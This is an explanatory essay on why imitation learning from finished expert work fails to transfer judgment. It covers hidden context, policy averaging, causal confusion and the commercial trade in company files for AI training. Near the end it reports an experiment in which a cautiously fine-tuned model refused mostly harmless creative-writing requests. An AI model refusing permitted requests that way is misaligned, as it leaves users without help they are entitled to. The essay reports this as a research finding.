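# When Imitating Expert Outcomes Fails to Transfer the Expert's Judgment

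## What finished expert work records and what it leaves out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. The expert can be a person or another model. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer the term "teacher" because whoever supplies the examples need not be good at the task. Imitation learning appeals to AI companies because they don't have to define success. Learning by trial and error requires a score, and nobody has a reliable formula for scoring a legal memo, but many good memos already exist for a model to imitate.

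Most records of expert work contain the finished product without the steps that led to it. Firms keep the merged code patch, the signed memo and the published analysis because those are what they needed. A company that trains a model on these records usually hopes it will learn something more general, the expert's judgment. Judgment here means how the expert gets from a situation to a decision, including knowing what to find out first. Whether the model learns it depends on what the records leave out, and the resulting problems vary with the omission.

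### From recorded actions to a trained model

A policy is a rule giving the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action *a* in each situation *s*. A programmer who responds to a failed test by reading the error log nine times out of ten, and otherwise rerunning the test, has a policy, even if she can't describe it. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. As Gavenski and colleagues point out, nobody can inspect a human expert's policy directly, so the learner has to learn from samples from the expert's trajectories.

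The simplest way to use those samples is behavior cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions. Given *N* recorded pairs of situation and action, training adjusts the learner's parameters θ to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This sum is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learner's policy gives to everything the expert did, taking the situations as given. A near-zero probability on something the expert did makes the sum very negative, so training pushes the policy to give every action the expert took a non-negligible probability. Suppose one situation appears ten times in the data and the expert chose action A seven of those times. The sum is highest when the learner gives A a probability of 0.7. Behavior cloning therefore reproduces how often the expert chose each action, given what the record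 includes about the situation. The formula has no term for whether an action worked or why the expert chose it.

Language models are usually trained to imitate through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example outputs. When the examples are an expert's, SFT is behavior cloning: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the log-likelihood of a whole answer is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens. A model trained this way on code patches learns to imitate someone who reads a bug report and some code, then types out the correct patch from top to bottom without running anything or asking anyone. The real programmer spent her afternoon on searches, test runs and messages, none of which are among the tokens that the model learns to predict.

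Training on an expert's records is off-policy because the data cover situations the expert reached. In on-policy training, the learner trains on situations it reached itself. When a learner trained off-policy has to act alone, its first odd choice leads to a situation the expert never reached, where the data offer little guidance and the next choice is likely to be worse. Researchers call the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead to covariate shift.

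### Two identical bug reports

Suppose a developer gets two bug reports a few months apart, both about an invoice total that is a cent too low. Both times, the cause is a function in a shared library (code that several teams' programs use) that cuts off fractions of a cent instead of rounding them. The surrounding code looks the same too.

The programmer can correct the library function, which changes the result for every program that uses it, or she can leave the library alone and do the rounding in the program that produces the invoice. Before deciding, she asks in chat whether other teams depend on the old behavior. The first time, a colleague says nobody does, and she fixes the library. The second time, she learns that the payments team checks its accounts against the truncated figures, so she makes the fix in the invoice program. From each job, the company keeps only the report, the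 code and the final patch. The other teams' code is stored elsewhere.

A learner trained on this pair gets identical inputs, so it can assign only one probability, *p*, to fixing the library. The log-likelihood of the two decisions is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. The best-fitting learner will therefore choose at random with even odds, although the developer had no doubt about either decision. A thousand such jobs would give a better estimate of how often she fixes the library, but still no way to tell which jobs she would fix it in.

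The colleague's answer is hidden context, information that shaped the expert's decision but is absent from the learner's input. The obvious problem this causes is the coin flip. A less obvious one arises because a language model's first lines become part of its input for the next ones. In the training data, every patch that opens with an edit to the library came from a job where the developer knew that no other team would mind. If she noted this in a comment in those patches, a model that happens to open with a library edit will tend to write the comment too, although nobody has told it that other teams won't mind. This is self-delusion, treating one's own action as evidence of knowledge that only the expert had.

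The finished work also leaves out her actions. She searched for other uses of the function, ran the tests, tried an edit that broke something, discarded it, and asked her colleague a question. If the company pasted the colleague's answer into each bug report before training, the learner would put the fix in the right place whenever somebody had supplied the answer, but it would never have seen anyone ask. This may well be the most serious omission for an agent that has to work on its own, because in a new job the relevant message typically doesn't exist until someone asks for it. One response is to record keystrokes and screens, and another is to infer the missing actions from successive saved versions of the work.

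Even a complete log of her searches and messages would not show her reasons, because it would not show which of the things she saw affected her decision. Perhaps all of last year's library fixes happened to follow reports from the billing team, while reports from the sales team happened to concern functions that other people relied on. A learner could then predict her patches very well from the sender's name, until the billing team reported a fault in a function that the payments team needs left alone. Relying on something that correlates with the expert's action but did not cause it is called causal confusion, and a test set drawn from the same year of patches would not reveal it.

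The last gap is the situations she never entered. She is competent and never wrecked the payments team's accounts, so the company has no record of her recovering from that. The learner, with its coin, will wreck them sooner or later, and because of covariate shift it will then have no example to follow. Recording what she did in more detail wouldn't help. Somebody has to find out what she would do in those situations, for instance by asking her about the states the learner gets into, as the DAgger procedure does.

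Finished work can still be useful training material. When the bug report and the code fully determine the patch, as with a misspelled variable name, there is no hidden context to miss. Patches also show much of the expert's craft, such as naming, layout, and which tests a careful person adds. Imitation does more damage when a larger share of the expert's decisions depended on information outside the record.

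### What AI companies are asking for

The size of that share has become commercially important because AI companies now pay for finished work and, increasingly, for the files around it. They use this material for both evaluation and training, and the omissions matter far less for evaluation.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark for comparing models with professionals on office tasks. It describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on a professional's actual work and made up of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable. Experts in the same occupation compare deliverables without being told who or what produced them. They can choose between two reports using only the finished work, without seeing either writer's search history.

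The benchmark also avoids most of the hidden context by design. Its creators excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, which would rule out the developer's exchange in chat, and they wrote the full context of each task into the prompt. In one experiment they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, dropping details such as where in the files to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. This result concerns a 2025 model at test time and isn't direct evidence about training. Still, the longer prompts contained what somebody, after the fact, thought a stranger would need to know, and people don't add that to ordinary company files.

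In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI, working with the training-data firm Handshake AI, was asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026), which is based on WIRED's report, each upload pairs a request, such as a manager's instruction, with the file the contractor produced in response, the same format as GDPval. eWeek says the uploads give OpenAI a human baseline to compare its models against. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, also based on WIRED's report, says instead that they help "train and evaluate" new models. Both quote the same internal OpenAI document, seen by WIRED, which gives the aim as "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks". This wording suggests the purpose was evaluation, though it doesn't rule out training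 on the same files later.

OpenAI also told the contractors to remove confidential material before uploading, including internal strategy and details of unreleased products. This seems like a responsible request, but it removes context that the files might otherwise have contained. For example, a memo's strange emphasis may make sense only to someone who knows about an unreleased product.

Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 WIRED report that brokers are asking companies to sell their internal documents, emails, Slack messages, tickets and, in some cases, call transcripts to AI labs for training. The proposals WIRED reviewed mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one email mentioned a possible $2 million. They also cited more than $45 billion in lab spending on private data, a figure that deserves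 some suspicion because it comes from people trying to close a sale. *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, a notice by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quotes a passage from WIRED's article in which the center's general counsel doubts that anonymizing the data can fully remove the privacy problem.

In November, a bankruptcy judge approved Google's $10 million purchase of the defunct Spirit Airlines' data (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The archive holds an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, and Google says it intends to train AI models on the data. After the flight attendants' union objected, Google agreed to remove identities and exclude several categories of records, including safety and disciplinary records. The excluded records presumably contained the reasons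 for a fair number of the airline's decisions.

*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business daily 科创板日报, uses an example to explain why someone would pay for a company's chats. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause in Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code repository holds the change. Together, these records show how people fix a fault, while the code change alone shows only the result. The article reports that Mercor, which supplies data to AI labs, offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code records, project files and meeting transcripts, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another firm. Warmly's chief executive turned down the offer.

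Handshake has been making a similar request of journalists. In *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2026), the reporter Jules Roscoe described how the company approached her. It offered $1,000 per case for the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, successive drafts, editor's markup and any later correction. It wanted "one story followed all the way through, rather than published articles alone". The company said it would use the material to test how well AI handles knowledge work, so even some buyers of test material now want more than the finished work.

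A company archive fills the four gaps left by a folder of patches only partly. It supplies the hidden context if the decisive message was sent in chat, but not if two people settled the matter in person. It contains some of the reasons as colleagues explained them to one another, sometimes in a tidied-up version. It has few of the searches and abandoned edits, and nothing about situations the staff never faced.

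Some buyers want files for purposes other than imitation. MIT Technology Review reported in October that the data company Surge AI uses purchased files to build simulated workplaces where agents practice tasks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The files supply the setting, but the agent takes its own actions and meets their consequences, so training can be on-policy. Nick Heiner, who leads that work at Surge, said that varied and searching conversations matter more than volume, so one firm's chat archive can sell for more than another firm's chats, emails and calendars combined. The founder of one failed crypto startup got roughly $25,000 for his code, the finished work, and expected about $15,000 for his workspace files. MIT Technology Review found that no company had published tests comparing training on such archives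 with the alternatives, so the prices reflect what buyers hope the extra files will teach a model.

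## When the expert knew something the record does not show

A buyer with a thousand finished patches could not make up for the missing context by getting a million, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Where behavior cloning ends up

Write *s* for what the learner sees, *c* for the hidden context, and π_E(*a* | *s*, *c*) for the expert's policy, which uses both. The company's records contain only *s* and *a*. Among jobs that look alike to the learner, each hidden context turns up with some frequency *p*(*c* | *s*). With unlimited data, the log-likelihood for each situation, averaged over decisions, becomes

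$$\sum_c p(c \mid s) \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s,c)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_c p(c \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s,c)$$

The learner's probability doesn't contain *c*, so the sum over *c* reduces to a single average policy, π̄. The expression is largest when the learner's policy equals π̄. Behavior cloning therefore converges to the expert's policy averaged over everything she might have known, provided the learner can represent any policy that depends only on what it sees. Weihs, Jain and colleagues call this result "policy averaging" in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020).

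An average of good policies can perform very badly. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. The agent ought to pick an end, walk until it can see whether the goal is there, and turn back if it isn't. The average of the expert's policies for the two ends steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If an end comes into view after nine steps in a straight line, the random walk takes 81 steps on average.

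The loss that remains has an exact size. A standard measure of how far the learner is from the expert is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the learner's, taken over the expert's actions. Averaged over the hidden context, it splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s,c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s,c)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]}_{I(A;C \mid S=s)} + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))$$

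Training can bring the last term to zero, but the term before it doesn't contain the learner's parameters θ. That term is the conditional mutual information between the expert's action and the hidden context, which measures how much better someone who already knows *s* could predict the action after also learning *c*. Averaged over situations, it is *I*(*A*; *C* | *S*). Yang, Qin and colleagues proved the identity for language models token by token in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same minimum. More data and a larger model don't change this term, because it depends only on the expert and on what the record leaves out.

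### The invoice bug with a 70/30 split

Suppose that in 70% of jobs that look like the invoice bug, no other team relies on the old rounding, and in the other 30% some team does. The developer already knows or finds out whether one does, so she always chooses the right fix. The learner converges to a probability of 0.7 for fixing the library. It is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time if it samples from its policy, and 70% of the time if it always picks the likelier fix.

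The higher score comes with a worse distribution of errors, since every mistake now harms another team. Suppose an unnecessary fix in the invoice program carries a penalty of 1, for some duplicated code, and a wrong change to the library carries a penalty of 20. The average penalty per job is then 6 for always changing the library and 4.41 for sampling. Always making the local fix would reduce it to 0.7, but imitation won't find that policy because its objective doesn't include the penalties.

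The leftover loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural; a fair coin flip carries 0.69). Averaged over a patch of 500 tokens, this is about a thousandth of a nat per token, so an engineer watching the average training loss would probably never notice it. Even an engineer who noticed it would have to know about *c* to identify the cause, because a programmer who on a whim names a variable `total` 70% of the time and `sum` otherwise also leaves 0.61 nats, and copying her whims does no harm.

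### The question the expert never had to ask

In the original example, the developer asked a colleague, and the company failed to keep the exchange. Suppose instead that she has worked there for years and remembers which teams depend on what. She reads the report and makes the right fix without asking anyone, so even a complete recording of her screen and chats would contain no question.

The worst effect of hidden context on imitation is that an expert who already has the answer never demonstrates how to find it, which is what the learner most needs to learn. In the formula for π̄, if the expert's probability of asking is zero for every value of *c*, the average is also zero, so even unlimited data would teach the learner never to ask.

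*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an old puzzle. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold, and −1 for listening at the doors. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it always opens the door with the gold without listening. The learner, which can't see where the tiger is, concludes that the expert picks doors at random and does the same. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the learner averages −45, while an agent that listens first gets 9 every time if listening is perfectly reliable. A more practical example is a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. People squeeze a fruit to check that it is ripe. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn a doubtful fruit around to look at the other side, which nobody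 in the demonstrations does.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses a maze with the same structure. The expert sees every neighboring square and never needs to turn to look, while the learner sees only three squares in front of it and has to turn.

Imitation can also make it harder for later trial-and-error training to supply the missing behavior, as a second example from Weihs and colleagues shows. Of four doors, the first needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. One of the others, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. An expert who knows the good door opens it immediately, so a learner that copies her picks among the three unlocked doors and averages −2/3. The learner then starts trial-and-error training with a policy that never tries the keypad. It has to unlearn what it copied before it can find the code by chance, so it would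 have been better off without the imitation phase. Language models start in a somewhat better position because they have read many examples of people asking questions before fine-tuning begins, but fine-tuning on the work of experts who didn't need to ask still makes them less likely to ask.

Researchers use the term "imitation gap" for the performance that imitation can't recover because the expert knew something the record doesn't show. Closing the gap requires something beyond the demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues infer what the expert was trying to achieve, add a prior over the penalty for exploring, and let the agent plan in a simulator. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary learner purely by imitation. Their main learner copies the expert where the auxiliary learner reproduces the expert's actions well, and follows a reward signal elsewhere.

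### When imitation can succeed anyway

Hidden context doesn't always ruin imitation, and causal inference offers a test for when it does. The test uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with the expert's action labeled *X* and the outcome, which the learner never observes, labeled *Y*. The first step is to delete the arrows that leave *X*, which removes the action's effects. If *X* and *Y* are still related, something else must link them. The learner then needs a set *Z* of variables it can observe such that, with *Z* held fixed, the diagram guarantees that no link remains.

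Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) call this condition the π-backdoor criterion in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. They proved that the learner can match the expert's results in every world consistent with the diagram if and only if such a *Z* exists. The learner does this by taking each action as often as the expert took it given *Z*. If no such *Z* exists, a particular dataset can sometimes still make imitation possible, but the diagram alone does not guarantee it.

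Their example of a case where imitation is impossible uses drone footage of highway traffic, which records the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front. The light influences both how the driver accelerates and how good that acceleration turns out to be, and nothing in the footage can make up for the missing light. In a toy version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1, while a learner that copies her action frequencies averages 0.5. Hidden context causes this problem when it affects both the expert's action and the result, so imitation would work if the light influenced the driver but made no difference to the outcome.

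*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a case where imitation is possible. A human driver reacts to car horns that a learner without a microphone can't hear, but the learner has cameras facing forward, back and sideways. In this example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so the learner can work out the driver's reaction from what it sees and match her perfectly. Without the side cameras, no policy averages better than 0.5.

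Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to sequences of decisions, where checking each decision separately isn't enough. In one of their examples, the expert's first action depends on a private fact, and her second action is right only in combination with the first. The learner can copy the second decision rule exactly and still average 0.5, because its own first action doesn't depend on the private fact. Their procedure therefore works backwards from the last decision. At each step it applies the single-decision test to a diagram where the learner, not the expert, makes all the later choices. An early decision can also pass if the later ones cancel its effect on the outcome. For example, a coding agent that opens the wrong file first may do no damage if its later steps don't depend on that choice.

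The library fix resembles the tail light. Other teams' reliance on the old rounding affects both the developer's choice and its consequences, but neither the report nor the surrounding code shows it. If the company adds a list of every program that calls the function and what each one expects, the learner has the *Z* it needs. A data builder can therefore use the criterion to identify which missing item to add, provided somebody can draw the diagram correctly. That seems feasible for a rounding bug but much harder for a legal memo.

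### Noise and shifting conditions

The driver saw the tail light, but some influences on the record are hidden from the expert as well, and a learner needs to treat these differently. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates the difference with airline pricing. The pricing experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, and the learner would benefit from inferring these. Recorded prices also move with operating costs that the experts didn't know when they set their margins. Because these costs persist, recent prices look like a good guide to the experts' decisions, and a learner that relies on them ends up imitating noise.

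Their method uses older history as what statisticians call an instrument. If the noise fades within *k* steps, whatever happened more than *k* steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The method predicts recent events from that older history and fits the policy to the predictions. In a simulated ticket market with 40 expert trajectories of 500 steps each, ordinary behavior cloning scored close to a random policy, whether or not it used history. The new method came closest to the expert. As the noise lasted longer, up to 20 steps, the new method's advantage shrank until it did about as well as a method that ignores the seasonal information.

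Shao and colleagues bound the imitation gap by a term that shrinks as the policy fits better, plus a term that depends on how much of the experts' private knowledge the history reveals, which more data can't shrink. Their method also assumes that noise is added to the action. Adding noise makes sense for a price or a steering angle but has no obvious meaning for a choice between two files.

Noisy measurements cause another problem when conditions change. A doctor might act on how sick a patient is, while the record contains only an imperfect lab value. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, show that behavior cloning can then learn a biased policy whether it uses the noisy value or ignores it, and that more data doesn't remove the bias. Their alternative, CausIL, estimates which action the expert would take most often if someone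 set the visible state to a given value and left the hidden state to vary as it does in the population. In tests on real vital signs from intensive care with simulated treatment decisions, CausIL made fewer errors than behavior cloning when the mix of patients or the quality of the measurements changed.

This is still an average, though a more robust one. If the hidden context doesn't depend on the visible state, CausIL's target in the invoice example is still to always fix the library. At a company where the proportions are reversed, a learner that kept following that rule would be right 30% of the time.

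### Why cloned models sound surer than they should

The averaging formula can also be read in a way that matters for language models. Sampling from π̄ is equivalent to drawing *c* at random from *p*(*c* | *s*) and then acting as the expert would if she had observed that value. In effect, the learner guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as the expert who knew it.

Some alignment researchers have concluded that imitating people miscalibrates a model whenever the model and the person know different things. A person who knows more than the model rarely asks questions or looks things up, so the model copies this habit and becomes overconfident. If the model knows more than the person, it copies questions it doesn't need to ask and may ignore what it knows to reach the person's worse decision. This is wasteful but usually less dangerous.

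The expert and the model can also differ in ability. Someone good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model that imitates her will use one too seldom if its own arithmetic is poor. One could try to put everything the expert knew into the model's input, but if something is left out, the model will guess and answer fluently, without any warning that information was missing.

The learner in the invoice example is calibrated in the sense that it gives the library fix a probability of 0.7 and that fix is right 70% of the time. But the patch conveys too much confidence, because it reads as though its author had checked.

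With factual questions, the hidden context is the expert's memory. A person writing a model answer states a birthplace she happens to know, and fine-tuning trains the model to state birthplaces whether or not it has learned them. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this idea in a controlled experiment that varied how many fine-tuning questions had answers the model hadn't already learned. The model learned those answers slowly, and as it did, its tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) rose linearly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples. Changing those training answers to "I don't know" can therefore teach the model to respond that way to unfamiliar questions.

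In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke human-written answers into single claims and quizzed a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, to see which claims it could already recall. They then trained versions of the model on answers in which it could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. Every version had the same prompts and the same 302 examples of refusing to answer. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the version trained on claims it could already recall got 51.8% of its claims right, compared with 39.5% and 39.1% for the others.

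The first version declined to write 214 biographies, the second 13 and the third 4, although all three were trained on the same number of refusals. It seems the model could learn when to refuse only if the other examples didn't also reward it for making claims it had no basis for. However, the cautious version also stated fewer true facts (2,679, against 4,268 for the half-known version). In a related experiment, Becker and colleagues found that a model trained on known claims refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, and most of the refused prompts were harmless requests for creative writing.

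Imitated overconfidence is only part of the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the 2024 result and found that learning new facts lowered a model's accuracy on facts it used to know by about 15 percentage points. They then taught it up to a million invented places. When the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When the names were random identifiers, it fell by at most 4. Both versions trained the model equally to assert things it didn't know, so the difference must come from new facts interfering with similar old ones. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points.

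These results are more compatible than they first appear. Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, while the argument from imitation is mainly about questions the model could never answer. The refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment are more relevant to questions of that second kind, though they come from one small model.

Language models also hallucinate for reasons that arise before they see any expert's demonstrations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others, Vempala argues that a model with well-calibrated probabilities after pretraining will still produce falsehoods if it can't tell true statements from false ones. Later training could fix this, but most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. He proposes giving 1 point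 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3, a guess is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, so the 70% bet on the library fix would no longer be worthwhile.

### What still transfers

According to Mammadov and colleagues, imitation loses nothing if the expert's extra information makes no further difference to her action once we know what the learner sees. The conditional mutual information between the two is then zero. This can happen in two ways.

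Sometimes the expert's decision doesn't depend on *c*, as with the developer's naming and layout, which are the same whatever the payments team needs. Other decisions depend on *c* only some of the time. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) describes a driver whose speed normally depends on a speed limit that is missing from the data. A learner averages her speeds, which works badly on winding roads. In heavy traffic she ignores the limit and goes as fast as the cars around her allow, so the learner can match her there. An expert's records may therefore teach more when she was working under tight constraints than when she was using her discretion.

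In other cases the visible situation reveals *c*. A comment above the function might warn that the payments team relies on truncation. *ViCuR* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, describes the ideal case, in which the teacher's extra cue is fully determined by an image the student can also see, so there is no information gap. The student still has to learn to find the evidence in the image, but more data and a better model can help.

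Clues that appear in only some jobs reduce the leftover loss in proportion to the share of jobs that have them. If half of the invoice jobs contained a comment that showed which fix was right, and the rest kept the 70/30 split, the loss would fall from 0.61 to about 0.31 nats. A learner that picks the likelier fix would then be right 85% of the time.

For an agent, though, "visible" covers only what it has already opened. It may be able to search the other teams' code and find out whether anyone needs the old rounding. The developer remembered the answer, so none of her patches gives the agent a reason to search.

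## Causal confusion: copying signs of a decision instead of its causes

Suppose the company adds to every bug report a list of the programs that call the faulty function and what each one expects, so that everything that decided the developer's choice is now visible. Her patches may still be just as predictable from which team sent the report, as they were when every library fix happened to follow a report from the billing team.

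The log-likelihood is the same whether the learner works through the list or reads only the team's name, so the result depends on which rule is easier to learn, and a team name is a single word. Supplying the cause of a decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will use it.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two models with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's images show the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both models fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

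An effect of braking can predict braking because drivers brake for many frames in a row. In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, arrows run from the previous state and the previous action to the parts of the present state, and from some of those parts to the present action. A pedestrian in the last frame made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is usually still there in this frame, so the driver brakes again. The past is a confounder, a common cause that links the light to the present braking although no arrow runs from one to the other.

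Once the learner is driving, the light no longer indicates when to brake, because it depends on the learner's own braking. If the learner hasn't braked, the light is off, so it doesn't brake for the pedestrian. Testing the learner on held-out recordings won't reveal this, since the expert is driving in those too and the light still follows her decisions.

To test whether the light causes the driver to brake, someone could switch it on and off by hand and watch whether the braking changes. Researchers in causal inference write the result as *p*(*A* | do(*X*)), the distribution of the expert's action *A* when somebody sets the state *X* instead of observing it. De Haan and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a learner whose model matches the expert's *p*(*A* | do(*X*)) for every *X* must have identified the right causes.

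Statistics on the recordings alone help much less. In MountainCar, a standard exercise where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the expert's action shares 0.377 bits of information with the car's position and 0.707 bits with its speed, which are the action's two true causes. It shares 0.654 bits with the previous action, which isn't a cause, so a ranking by correlation would put the previous action above position. The usual correction is to measure how much information is still shared when the past is held fixed. But the past almost completely determines the car's present position and speed, so all three figures drop below 0.03 bits, and a standard causal-discovery algorithm would find no cause for the action.

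### More information, worse driving

To measure how much causal confusion harms a learner, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's input in five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they showed the previous action as a symbol on the screen. The comparison learners had the same architecture and demonstrations, but saw either random noise in place of the previous action or the unaltered screen.

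All the learners reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. The rewards of learners that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while learners that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action had lower held-out loss but played worse.

One could object that the researchers planted the misleading input themselves. They therefore also reproduce figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game GTA V from an overhead view, with and without a history of the car's own positions:

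| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out "perplexity" (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The first row is probably a logarithmic loss, since a true perplexity can't be below 1. The model with history predicted the expert better, yet it drove little more than half as far and collided almost twice as often. The collision counts varied widely between runs, and the figures don't show which part of the history the model relied on. Still, causal confusion would produce this pattern, and here it appeared without anyone planting a misleading cue.

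The lower loss also means that more recordings of the same kind would only reinforce the model's use of the history. In the invoice example, the sender and the list of callers were equally good predictors, so a few unusual jobs in the data would favor the list. But in the driving data, the history predicts the expert's actions better than the current view alone does.

### Choosing the inputs by experiment

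De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network to imitate the expert under every possible selection of inputs. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ selections. Each is a mask *G*, a list of ones and zeros in which a zero hides the corresponding input. During training they draw masks at random, multiply the inputs *X* by the mask, and give the network both the result and the mask itself. Training minimizes

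$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\big]$$

where *f* is the network, φ its parameters and ℓ the error in predicting the expert's action *A*. The network needs to see the mask because it otherwise couldn't tell a hidden input from one whose value is really zero. The result is 2ⁿ policies in a single network, including one that brakes for the light and one that brakes for pedestrians.

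Choosing among them requires evidence from outside the demonstrations. One way to get it is to run the policies. The method draws a mask, lets the corresponding policy attempt the task, and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and later draws are more likely to include the inputs that seem to help. After enough runs, the method keeps the most probable mask. The regression makes it unnecessary to try every mask, which would be infeasible even for Pong, where 30 inputs give about a billion masks. However, it assumes that each input's contribution is independent of the others.

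The alternative method runs the mixture of policies, finds the states where the policies disagree most, asks the expert what she would do there, and keeps the mask that best predicts her answers. In the invoice example, it would show the developer a billing-team report about a function that the payments team needs left alone. A single answer could distinguish the two rules, which even a thousand more ordinary patches would not do.

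In MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs brought the rewards close to those of a learner that had never seen the previous action, and the method selected the correct inputs. Expert queries closed only part of the gap, but they used far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do about as well. Trial runs helped in all three Atari games, but expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues suspect the queries failed because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

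Both versions need inputs that can be hidden separately. An image has no ready-made list of features, so the researchers first trained a network to compress each screen into a few dozen numbers, each of which ideally tracks one feature. When they scrambled MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Features are also hard to separate in text. If a company deletes the sender's name from a bug report, the billing team's writing style remains and is harder to remove. Trial runs also need a score, which tests can provide for a bug fix but not for a legal memo.

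### The copycat problem

Some remedies use only the recordings, so they must get extra knowledge from another source. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) get it by assuming that the previous action is what misleads the imitator.

One example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action predicts her action correctly in every frame except the one where she starts to move. It would be 99.5% accurate on a recording of 200 frames, but if it drove the car, the car would wait forever. A policy that responds to the light but errs on 2% of the frames would score lower and still get the car through the junction.

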